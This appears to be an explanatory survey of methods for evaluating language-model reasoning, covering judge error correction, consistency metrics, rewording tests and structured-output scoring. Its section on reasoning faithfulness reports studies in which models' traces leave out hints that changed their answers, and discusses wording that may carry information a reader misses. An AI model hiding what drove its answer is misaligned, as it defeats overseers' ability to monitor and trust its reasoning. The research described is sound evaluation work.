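When a second person marked 50 of the students' answers, none of the marks differed by that much, so unclear marking rules can't explain the judges' errors. Untidy writing doesn't seem to be the main cause either. The researchers rewrote 72 badly misgraded answers in a standard style without changing the logic, and the judges still badly misgraded 88.9% of them.

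Mao and colleagues suggest that students make more varied and surprising mistakes than models do. A small language model assigned much lower probabilities to the steps in students' errors than to those in models' errors. This is only a correlation, but whatever the cause, an evaluator who tested Gemini 3 Pro on model-written answers would expect fewer than half as many serious errors as it makes on students' work.

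### Correcting a reported rate

A judge's mistakes can distort the rate of flawed reasoning it reports. Suppose that 20% of a set of solutions are flawed, and the judge catches 60% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 solutions, it flags 120 of the 200 flawed ones and 40 of the 800 sound ones. The reported rate is therefore 16% instead of 20%, and a quarter of the flagged solutions are sound.

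Let p be the true share of flawed solutions, s the judge's catch rate and f its false-alarm rate. The reported rate r is

r = sp + f(1 − p) = f + (s − f)p

and solving for p gives

p = (r − f) / (s − f)

In the example, this gives (0.16 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.20, which is the true rate. Like Ren and colleagues' panel, this judge overcounts flaws when they are rare. The reported and true rates match when p = f / (1 − s + f), which is about 11% for this judge.

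Dividing by s − f also magnifies uncertainty. If the evaluator estimated the 60% catch rate from only 50 flawed solutions, the estimate has a standard error of about seven percentage points. The corrected figure would be 23% if the catch rate were 53%, and 18% if it were 67%. When s and f are nearly equal, the judge's flags carry almost no information, so the formula is useless.

A more serious problem arises when s and f are measured on a different kind of solution from the ones being evaluated. In one of Sun and colleagues' control tests, GPT-5 caught 97.5% of flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 51.6% of those with right answers. Suppose the judge in the example catches 60% of flawed solutions with right answers, but the evaluator measures its catch rate on solutions with wrong answers and gets 97%. The formula then gives (0.16 − 0.05) / (0.97 − 0.05), or about 12%, which is further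 from the true 20% than the uncorrected 16%.

Even with the answers matched, a checker's overall catch rate depends on the mix of flaws in the test. GPT-oss-20B caught 93.7% of the circular solutions but only 22.8% of the shuffled ones. Rates measured on VAIR's planted flaws may therefore not apply to the mistakes that models make naturally.

A safer method is to have experts check random samples of both the solutions the judge flagged and those it passed. In the example, the judge flags 160 solutions and passes 840. Suppose experts check 100 from each group and find flaws in 75 of the flagged solutions and 10 of the others. The estimated share of flawed solutions is then 0.16 × 0.75 + 0.84 × 0.10, or about 20%, and it doesn't rely on error rates from any other dataset.

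## Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

A perfect checker of reasoning steps could show that a trace is a sound argument for the answer, but not that the trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects what determined the answer. The two properties are separate because, as Nwadike and colleagues point out, a faithful trace can still be wrong.

### Four combinations

The question about the train that covers 126 kilometres in three hours can illustrate all four combinations of soundness and faithfulness. In each case the model gives the right answer, 42.

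| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | The model writes "126 ÷ 3 = 42" and gets its answer from that division. | The model copies 42 from an answer key left in the prompt, then writes "126 ÷ 3 = 42". |
| Unsound | The model writes "most trains travel at 42 kilometres an hour" and answers 42 for that reason. | The model copies 42 from the answer key, then writes "126 ÷ 2 = 42". |

The two sound reasoning traces are identical, so nobody could tell them apart by reading. Researchers instead change the prompt or the trace and see what happens to the answer.

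A reasoning trace (also called a chain of thought) can be unfaithful in three ways, and no single test detects all of them. The model may write the trace after it has reached its answer. Davies and Bearman (2026) describe the other two in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. A model may need to write a long text to compute its answer, even though the words don't describe the computation. The exact wording may also carry information that an ordinary reader would miss.

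### Planting a hint

One test asks a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the researcher concludes that the hint influenced the answer and checks whether the trace acknowledges it:

faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose trace acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

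A trace that never mentions the professor has left out something that affected the answer.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 and found that biased prompts changed models' answers without the bias appearing in the written reasoning. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues tried six types of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

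Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with 498 questions, and collected 10,276 influenced answers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the traces. The faithfulness rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation.

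These rates depend heavily on the set-up. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that the difference may be due to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model.

The measured rate also depends on the grader. A second grader accepted any trace that contained a telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", and sent the remaining traces to three LLM judges. The overall rate was 82.6% with this grader and 69.7% with Claude, and for the professor hints it was 97.3% and 53.9%, respectively. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with one grader and seventh with the other. Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint, so it could reject a trace that the phrase search accepted for mentioning the professor in passing.

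The main objection to the test is that an unmentioned hint may still affect the answer through the written reasoning, a point that Nwadike and colleagues take from Zaman and Srivastava. A hint at option C might lead the model to write arguments for C that then determine its answer. In that case the written reasoning would have produced the answer even though it left out the hint.

Some of the switches may also be due to chance, because Young compared one run with the hint and one without. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as definitive, because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. The test also misses cases where the model uses a hint that supports the answer it would have given anyway, since the answer doesn't change.

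In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes to predict whether a model would use a hint, based on its activations before it had written any reasoning. The probes predicted this as well as an LLM that read the whole trace. This suggests that the hint often takes effect early, but it doesn't prove that the trace was irrelevant, because the activations may predict which arguments the model is about to write.

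### Cutting the trace short

Another test is to stop the trace partway and make the model answer immediately. If the answer is the same after a fifth of the trace, the rest was probably unnecessary. Young reports that Lanham and colleagues tried this on Claude models in 2023, as well as inserting mistakes into the trace and rewording it, and found that the trace's influence on the answer varied greatly between tasks.

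However, a model that can answer without a reasoning trace may still use one when it has one. A person who knows 12 × 12 by heart can also get the answer by working it out on paper. This objection matters more as models get better at answering directly. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a September 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with no reasoning tokens.

| Questions | GPT-5.5, no trace | GPT-6 Astra, no trace |
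|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64% | 89% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| GSM1k (school maths) | 84% | 97% |

The comparison isn't exact, because Astra had a different system prompt and answered each question once instead of eight times. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute also found a large increase. The institute estimated how long humans take to solve the competition maths problems that each model gets right half the time without a reasoning trace. The estimate was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

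Cutting Astra's trace short on GPQA Diamond would leave most answers unchanged whether or not the model normally uses the trace. The test is more informative on questions the model gets wrong without a trace, so an evaluator should identify those first.

The Astra test also produced some evidence that text can help a model compute without describing the computation. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt as filler, accuracy on competition maths rose by about 12 percentage points. The gain on GPQA Diamond was under four points, and filler lowered the score on one other task. The filler was in the prompt, not in the model's own trace, so the result shows only that such an effect is possible.

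### Inserting an error

A researcher can also put a mistake into the reasoning and let the model continue. If the mistake carries through to the answer, the answer depended on that step. If the answer stays the same, the model may have produced it without using the written reasoning, but it may also have corrected the mistake, or no later step may have used the mistake.

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models partial solutions to problems from GSM8K. They altered the solutions in five ways, using 100 problems for each, and compared each altered solution with a correct one. Wrong arithmetic lowered average accuracy the most, from 96.4% to 78.4%. Unnecessary steps lowered it by only 0.4 points.

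The averages hide large differences between models. With wrong arithmetic, Ministral 3B's score fell from 80% to 22%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's went from 98% to 99%. If sensitivity to errors were a direct measure of faithfulness, the small model's reasoning would be far more faithful than Claude's.

GPT-4o-mini received a solution containing the error 42 + 14 = 54, halved the 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. Gemini 3 Flash received one containing 40 − 7 = 89, called it a typo, recalculated 33 and got the right answer. Mistral Large received the same error and also answered correctly, but it only said it would correct any mistakes, then wrote 33 without mentioning the 89. The new text supports the answer in both correct responses, but only Gemini's identifies the error.

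Because the researchers supplied the partial solutions, the models may have treated them as someone else's work. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, altered models' own traces instead. They used nine open-weight models and 600 maths, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all the models had solved. They stopped each trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and made one of seven changes:

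- harmless changes: a correct step by another model, or a paraphrase of the trace so far
- noise: random characters, or a paragraph from Wikipedia
- misleading changes: a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, or the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic

The same model then continued the altered trace eight times. It counted as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

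Most models recovered almost every time, though early changes did more harm and the smallest model did worst. The two strongest stayed above 99% accuracy even with as many as five wrong steps interspersed with their own reasoning. Models often began to recover by expressing doubt. After a false fact about multiplying by 9, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the problem statement. Such responses show that the model used the text at least enough to reject part of it, even though its final answer didn't change.

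Recovery also depended much more on which model finished the trace than on which model started it. QwQ-32B was robust on 97.1% of problems when it continued altered traces from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The smaller model was robust on 67.1% when it continued altered traces from QwQ-32B, and on 65.3% when it continued its own.

These results measure robustness, not faithfulness. Every model had already solved every problem, so the models may have been able to answer many of them with a damaged trace or no trace at all.

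Developers may also be able to train models to repair errors. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on solutions that began with a mistake. It then solved 24% of problems with a planted error, compared with 19% for a copy trained without such mistakes. The test had only 100 problems, so the gap could be due to chance. If the effect is real, training could make a model less sensitive to inserted errors without making its written reasoning any less faithful.

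### Rewording the trace

The paraphrase test rewords the trace without changing its meaning, then lets the model continue from there. If accuracy falls, Davies and Bearman take this as a sign that the exact wording was helping the model in a way that a reader could not see.

In von Recum and colleagues' experiments, paraphrasing a trace lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change. Their data suggest that this happened because the models checked their work less. Normally, about 15% of the sentences in a trace expressed doubt, compared with about 7% in the paraphrased traces and about 8% in the models' continuations. The reasoning also became 22% to 62% shorter for seven of the nine models. The paraphrase had apparently removed phrases such as "let me check", and the models then continued in the same confident style. Accuracy can therefore fall because the style changed, even if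 the original wording carried no hidden content.

If accuracy doesn't fall, the result is also ambiguous, because the model may rely on the meaning of the steps, which the paraphrase preserved, or it may not rely on the steps at all.

### Predicting what the model will do

A different approach starts from what a faithful explanation should be good for. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that it should help an observer predict how the model will answer similar questions. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, yes-or-no style decisions about matters such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer to a slightly different case, with and without its explanation. The score is

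gain = (a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

where a₀ is the accuracy of the predictions without the explanation and a₁ is the accuracy with it. If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of the 20 points of error, so the gain is 30%.

The models' gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, and the conclusions were the same when reasoning traces replaced the explanations written for the user. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let four men die instead of swerving into four women. It explained that it preferred not to take active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the genders.

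An explanation could help predict a model's behavior without describing how the model reached its answer. Mayne and colleagues partly address this concern by showing that models' own explanations helped more than explanations other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. A merely plausible explanation should not have that advantage. However, the evidence comes from simple two-way decisions and may not extend to long mathematical traces.

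Mayne and colleagues also argue that hint tests will become less useful, because hints will mislead better models less often. In the open-weight models Young studied, hints still changed 20% to 45% of answers, depending on the model.

There is little public evidence for the newest commercial models. Davies and Bearman reviewed what three leading developers had disclosed by mid-October 2026 and found that none reported a full set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic's scores show that unfaithful reasoning persists but is less common in its more powerful models. OpenAI's results suggest that GPT-6 Astra is less faithful than an earlier model in some scenarios. Google DeepMind does not report such tests systematically. The developers use different methods, so their results can't be compared directly. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), progress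 on one test may not carry over to another because each measures only a proxy for faithfulness.

### Scoring steps when faithfulness is unknown

Without evidence that the written reasoning is faithful, a step-level score measures only the quality of the written argument for the answer. The wrong steps that Xie and colleagues' judge found in correct answers are therefore faults in what the model wrote. Some of those answers may have come from a better computation that the text misdescribes.

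A good argument is enough for some readers. A proof establishes its theorem regardless of how the author found it. A lawyer reviewing a draft legal opinion mainly needs to know whether the facts and the law support the conclusion.

Faithfulness matters when someone wants to know why the model gave its answer, or what it will do next. Mayne and colleagues illustrate this with two patients who differ only in age. If the model diagnoses heart disease in one and not the other, age made the difference. A trace that discusses only chest pain and cholesterol might contain no false step, but a doctor who relied on it would not learn that age changed the diagnosis. An LLM judge with answer confirmation bias has the same problem, because its written check of the steps may not have determined its verdict. Developers could also train a model to write better steps and see no improvement in its answers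 if the answers never depended on those steps.

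## Consistency across repeated runs and reworded questions

Even if a model's written reasoning did produce its answer, the model may fail when asked the same question again or in different words. Evaluators test for this by running each question several times, rewording it, or both.

### Measures of repeated success

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a question succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. G-Pass@k is the chance that at least a chosen share τ of the k attempts succeed. Setting τ to 1 gives pass^k, and setting it to 1/k gives pass@k. With k = 1, all three equal accuracy.

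To estimate them, an evaluator runs the question n times, where n is at least k, and counts the c correct responses. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

G-Pass@k = Σ C(c, j) × C(n − c, k − j) / C(n, k), for j from ⌈τk⌉ to k

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a (0 if b is larger than a), and ⌈τk⌉ is τk rounded up. Each formula gives the share of all possible groups of k runs that meet the condition. The evaluator computes it for every question and then takes the average.

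Suppose a model gets a question right in 8 of 10 runs. There are 210 ways to pick four of the 10 runs, and 70 of them contain only correct responses, so pass^4 is 70/210, or 33%. Only two runs failed, so every group of four contains a correct response and pass@4 is 100%. G-Pass@4 with τ = 0.75 requires at least three of the four responses to be correct. That is true of 182 groups, so G-Pass@4 is 87%.

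A simpler estimate of pass^4 is 0.8⁴, or 41%, but this method overestimates it on average. If a model gets a question right half the time, its true pass^2 is 25%. Two runs will both succeed a quarter of the time, both fail a quarter of the time, and split half the time. Squaring the observed share of correct runs gives 100%, 0% and 25% in these cases, for a weighted average of 37.5%. The formula gives 100%, 0% and 0%, for a weighted average of 25%.

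### Two models that average 80%

A steady model with 80% accuracy solves the same 80% of questions in every run, while a variable model with the same accuracy has an independent 80% chance on each question in each run.

| Measure | Steady model | Variable model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| pass@8 | 80% | 99.9997% |
| G-Pass@8, τ = 0.5 | 80% | 99.0% |
| G-Pass@8, τ = 0.75 | 80% | 79.7% |
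| pass^8 | 80% | 16.8% |

The variable model's pass^8 is 0.8⁸ and its pass@8 is 1 − 0.2⁸. If runs are independent, these two models are the extremes for 80% accuracy, so any model with that accuracy has a pass^8 between about 17% and 80% and a pass@8 between 80% and almost 100%. Where it falls in these ranges depends on whether its failures are concentrated on a few questions or spread over many.

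The variable model scores lower on pass^8, but its errors are easier to fix. If a program asks it each question nine times and takes the majority answer, that answer will be right about 98% of the time. Voting doesn't help the steady model, because it gives the same wrong answers every time.

Pass@k is the right measure when a check, such as a test suite for code or a proof checker, can identify a successful attempt. A developer can then generate eight solutions and keep one that passes. Without such a check, the user can't tell which of the eight answers is right. Pass@k can also be misleading on multiple-choice questions, since random guessing among four options gives a pass@8 of 90%.

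Pass^k suits a task that recurs in the same form and has to work every time without anyone checking. It's less useful for a batch of different tasks, because both models have the same 17% chance of getting all eight right when the questions are different and drawn at random. G-Pass@k suits systems that tolerate some failures or take a vote, and plain accuracy is enough for someone who asks once and reads the answer.

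All of these measures need enough runs to be reliable. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) ran eleven models 80 times on each of four sets of competition problems, then checked how many runs it took to reproduce the final ranking. On one set, average accuracy needed about 27 runs and pass@k about 49. On another, the figures were about 44 and 70, and on the two AIME sets the pass@k ranking often had not settled after 80 runs. The comparison favours accuracy somewhat, because the final ranking was based on average accuracy and pass@k measures something else. Even so, average accuracy is probably the better choice for ranking models from only a few runs.

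### What repeated runs have found

*One Run Is Not Enough* (Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho, November 2026) reports a test using data science questions from University of Edinburgh courses, with 100 runs per question. Each response was scored on whether it completed the task, gave the right answer and included code that ran. The paper then measured instability, or how much the score varied between runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o's instability was 0 on easy data preparation tasks and 0.81 on hard ones. It reached 0.99 on medium-difficulty chart tasks and 1.00 on hard supervised learning tasks, which involve building a model that predicts outcomes from labelled examples. Ni and colleagues compare a single run on such questions to a coin toss.

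GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence about current models. The study used only 41 of the benchmark's 100 questions, split across many combinations of topic and difficulty, so some figures must be based on very few questions. A model that fails every time has an instability score of 0, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model performs well.

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of an improvement in newer models' accuracy can come from consistency. The researchers gave models 90 cases in which a large software system had failed and asked which component caused each failure. They ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol three times each, using two kinds of agent. One queried the system's records through a database language, and the other, Codex, was a general coding agent that wrote its own analysis programs.

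With either agent, moving from Luna to Sol raised average accuracy by 16 to 18 percentage points, but raised the share of cases solved in at least one run by only 2 to 7 points. The share solved in some runs but not all fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. Luna succeeded in all three runs on roughly half the cases, and Sol on about four in five. Most of the accuracy gain therefore came from cases that Luna could already solve some of the time.

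A comparison based on one run of the weaker model could easily mislead, since Luna with Codex scored 62%, 69% and 76% on its three runs. Sol with Codex stayed between 86.7% and 87.8%. (Three runs still make a model look more consistent than it is. A model with a 90% chance on a question will succeed three times in a row 73% of the time.)

### Very rare failures

A model that is right 99.9% of the time fails about 1,000 times in a million questions, and one that is right 99.999% of the time fails about 10 times. A benchmark of a few hundred questions can't distinguish them. An evaluator would need about ten million samples to estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of one-tenth of that rate.

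Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, reduced this number by looking where failures were most likely. They used nine templates in the style of *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a benchmark that turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with replaceable names and numbers. Each of the nine produced about 100,000 versions of a question. After a first round of sampling, their method more often picks names and numbers linked to failures, then corrects for this oversampling. For example, if half the samples come from a group that makes up only 1% of all versions, each failure in that group counts as 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, of a failure.

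In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer samples than uniform sampling for the same precision, though most of the savings were far smaller. On one template, the estimated failure rate was 2.4 times higher for Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.0614%) than for gpt-oss-20b (0.0254%), though both models were right more than 99.9% of the time. But Kim and colleagues counted a failure only when the majority vote of 16 responses was wrong or tied. Voting removes most random slips, so these rates mainly reflect questions that a model consistently gets wrong, not how often a single response fails. The study covered only three small models.

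The remaining failures were heavily concentrated. On one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction in the question was 2/7. In one case, it gave 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. On another template, 86% of Qwen's failures involved a ratio with a single cup of water, which led the model to convert cups into teaspoons unnecessarily. At this level of accuracy, the models behaved much like the steady model, with errors that a developer could find and fix.

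### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), Google DeepMind's benchmark of simple tasks, combines repeated runs with changes to the question. It has 136 families of four questions: an original and three variants that change details such as names, clause order or image layout but keep the task and its difficulty. One task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those at the front with no steam rising from them. Others involve reordering text or following simple instructions.

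Each of 18 models answered every question six times. From these runs the researchers estimated family pass^4, the chance that a model gets all 16 responses right when it answers each of the four questions four times:

family pass^4 = pass^4(question 1) × … × pass^4(question 4)

They then averaged the result over the families. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Accuracy | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
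|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on accuracy but 29 points behind on family pass^4. Much of this increase comes from requiring all 16 responses to be correct. A model with an independent 99% chance of getting each response right would get all 16 right only 85% of the time. Refusals also count as failures, and without them Opus's score would be 4.4 points higher.

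The researchers also report family pass@4, the chance that at least one of the 16 responses is right, which was 98.5% or more for all 18 models. They conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, which is too strong because a model that can solve only one of the four questions in a family still gets full marks on this measure. On average, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from questions that a model got wrong all six times.

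The single-question columns are better evidence about consistency. GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@4 and pass^4 differ by only 0.4 points, so it is very close to the steady model, and nearly all its failures are on questions it almost never solves. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite has a gap of 31 points. The gap would be about 77 points if it had the same independent chance of solving every question, so it falls between that case and the steady model.

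These scores don't show how often models fail at everyday tasks, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of a group of earlier models had failed. People's answers to the original questions were correct 90.8% of the time. Someone with an independent 90.8% chance on each question would get all four in a family right only 68% of the time. The researchers didn't test people on the variants or ask them the same question twice, so the human family pass^4 is unknown.

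Longer reasoning made answers more consistent on text tasks but helped much less with images. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family pass^4 from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

### Changing the question

A rewording test is fair only if the new question is as clear and as difficult as the original. Each common kind of rewording can change a question's clarity or difficulty.

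| Change | What should stay the same | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Facts and answer | The new wording is ambiguous |
| Reordered options | Text of the right option | An option such as "both A and B" changes its meaning |
| New names or symbols | Structure and method | A new name suggests something relevant |
| New numbers | Method | The arithmetic becomes harder |
| Irrelevant clause | Answer | A careful reader thinks the clause matters |

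Early tests found that changing a question could greatly reduce accuracy. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports that reordering a question's premises lowered accuracy by more than 30% in one 2024 study, and that adding a single clause lowered it by up to 65% in GSM-Symbolic. Many readers took results like these as evidence that language models match patterns rather than reason.

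Large drops seem to have become less common as models have improved. The same 2026 paper describes a new test that applies seven kinds of change, at increasing strength, to the 100 questions behind GSM-Symbolic. Distracting material caused a collapse in only one model, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The stronger models mostly handled changes in format and wording.

Humanity's First Exam tested the newest models and found that, for the top 12, pass^4 differed by at most 4.5 points between the original questions and the variants. This suggests that rewording a new question has little effect on average. Because the originals were newly written, the result doesn't show whether models do better on famous questions they may have memorised.

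The average can hide large effects on individual questions. In one family of spatial-reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Of the 108 runs on that variant, 78 failed, compared with only 11 failed runs on the other three questions combined. The family had passed a manual check for ambiguity, so the change apparently made the question much harder for models in a way the reviewers didn't expect.

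### From a drop in accuracy to a claim about reasoning

A lack of reasoning is only one possible cause of a lower score on altered questions. The arithmetic may be harder, and the gpt-oss-20b errors show that a single fraction can cause mistakes even when the model has set up the problem correctly. A supposedly irrelevant clause may also be relevant. If the train question added that 20 of the 180 minutes were spent at stations, the intended answer would still be 42 kilometres, but a model that subtracted the stops and answered 47.25 would have interpreted the question differently, and its reasoning might be sound.

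If the model memorised the original questions, its first score overstates its ability. The new questions partly remove that advantage, so the lower score is the better estimate. A model that falls from 90% to 80% after the numbers change still solves most of the new questions, and it can't simply have memorised their answers, although it may be applying a familiar method.

The drop may also be within sampling error. GSM-Symbolic compared the scores on 50 new versions of its 100 questions with the score on the originals, and found a significant difference for most models. Ivanova and colleagues objected in 2025 that its test treated the original score as exact, even though that score also comes from a limited sample. The objection matters for Gemma 2 27B, a Google model from 2024, which scored 92.0% on the originals and averaged 88.3% on the new versions, with a standard deviation of 2.56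 points. If the original set is treated as one more version, its score is only 1.4 standard deviations above the average, which isn't unusual. For Phi-2, the same calculation gives 3.3, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reports a rerun of the benchmark on 15 older open models. All 15 scored lower on the new versions, with a median drop of 3.4 points. These results aren't 15 independent confirmations, because the models all answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to be slightly easier than their variants, every model would tend to drop.

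Comparing the same questions before and after the change gives a more sensitive test. *TEMPER* (2026), a study of how emotional wording affects quantitative reasoning, uses McNemar's test:

χ² = (a − b)² / (a + b)

where a is the number of questions that the change turned from right to wrong, and b is the number it turned from wrong to right. A value above about 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. If 12 of 100 questions get worse and 4 get better, χ² is 4 and the drop is just significant. If 20 get worse and 12 get better, accuracy falls by the same 8 points but χ² is only 2.

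Small tests can rarely reach that threshold. *INDUCTION* (2026) describes a pilot in which models had to find logical formulas for 30 problems, before and after the researchers replaced symbols such as P and Q with invented words. Gemini 3's score fell from 40.0% to 33.3%, and GPT-5.2's rose from 66.7% to 73.3%. Each change is a net difference of two problems, so χ² can't exceed 2.

Run-to-run variation further complicates the comparison. Between two runs of the same 100 questions, an average of 16 of the variable model's answers would change from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right. Someone who reworded the questions between runs could mistake all 32 changes for effects of the wording. Repeated runs of the original questions show how much change to expect without rewording.

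Some effects of wording hold up under paired tests. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) reports that shuffling the clauses of a logic problem significantly lowered reasoning models' performance, though clause order does not affect the answer. Shuffling can also make a problem harder for people to follow, so the result shows that the models depend on presentation, but not that they cannot reason.

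The wrong answers give more direct evidence of pattern matching. Humanity's First Exam used an LLM judge to classify them. In 8% of the wrong responses, the judge found that the model had accepted a false premise or had solved a well-known version of the puzzle and missed the changed detail, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition had been altered. The judge attributed 73% to errors in reading images, such as miscounting objects. A drop in accuracy alone would not have distinguished these errors from failures of reasoning.

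## Levels of correctness in structured output

A model can give the same answer on every run, but in a form that the program using it can't read. Structured output such as JSON may also hold dozens of values and be right in some respects and wrong in others, so evaluators check it at several levels.

### Six levels

Suppose a courier company uses a model to turn emails into delivery records. One email says that Ana Ruiz in Leeds is sending three parcels to Tom Hale in York, and that Tom's phone number is 555-0142. The schema requires the number of parcels, a sender and a recipient. Each person must have a name and a city, and may have a phone number.

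| Level | What it requires | An output that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Parses | A JSON parser can read the text | A comma after the last field |
| Satisfies the schema | All required fields are present and no rule is broken | No recipient |
| Right types | Each value is the expected kind of data | "3" as text instead of the number 3 |
| Right values | Every expected value occurs somewhere in the output | 4 parcels |
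| Right places | Each value is in the field where it belongs | Tom's phone number under the sender |
| Whole object | Nothing is wrong, missing or added | An invented phone number for Ana |

Most schemas declare types, so an output that satisfies the schema usually has the right types too. A schema check can't test whether the values are correct, because the schema doesn't include the email's content. Constrained decoding, which blocks tokens that would break the format, has the same limit. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, used it to raise schema compliance to 100% in five small models, but content errors remained.

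To score the higher levels, an evaluator turns each object into a list of paths. A path is the sequence of field names that leads to a value, such as recipient.phone. Here is the expected record beside one a model might produce:

| Path | Expected | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| sender.name | Ana Ruiz | Ana Ruiz |
| sender.city | Leeds | Leeds |
| sender.phone | – | 555-0142 |
| recipient.name | Tom Hale | Mr Tom Hale |
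| recipient.city | York | York |
| recipient.phone | 555-0142 | – |
| parcels | 3 | 3 |

Let G be the set of paths in the expected record, P the set in the model's output, and O the set of paths they share. G and P each have six paths here, and O has five. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, define three scores that give partial credit:

value accuracy = (number of paths in G that hold exactly the expected value) / |G|

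token F1 of a field = 2 × shared words / (words in the expected value + words in the output value)

structural F1 = 2|O| / (|G| + |P|)

They average token F1 over all the paths in G and count a missing path as zero. (They call this average "faithfulness", but it is unrelated to the faithfulness of reasoning traces.) A fourth score, value preservation, is the share of expected values that occur anywhere in the output (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Right Values, Wrong Places*).

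| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parses | | Yes |
| Satisfies the schema | | Yes |
| Right types | 6/6 | 100% |
| Value preservation | 5/6 | 83% |
| Value accuracy | 4/6 | 67% |
| Average token F1 | (1 + 1 + 0.8 + 1 + 0 + 1)/6 | 80% |
| Structural F1 | 2 × 5/(6 + 6) | 83% |
| Whole object | | No |

The extra "Mr" would do no harm, while the misplaced phone number would make the driver ring the wrong person. Value accuracy counts each as one wrong field. It also doesn't count added fields as errors, because it covers only the paths in the expected record. A model that filled every optional field with invented data could still have a value accuracy of 100%, though its structural F1 would fall and the whole object would not match.

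### Valid JSON with wrong values

Singh and colleagues' benchmark, published in April 2026, tests 21 models on three kinds of source. The largest part uses 5,000 sets of Wikipedia passages with questions that often require facts from more than one passage. The other two parts use 209 documents and 115 meetings. The models receive the documents and meetings as written transcripts, so the test doesn't measure how well they read images or understand speech.

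| Source | Best value accuracy | Model | Its schema compliance | Its whole objects correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | 83.0% | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 52.6% |
| Document transcripts | 67.2% | Gemma 4 31B | 99.5% | 11.3% |
| Meeting transcripts | 23.7% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | Under 1% |

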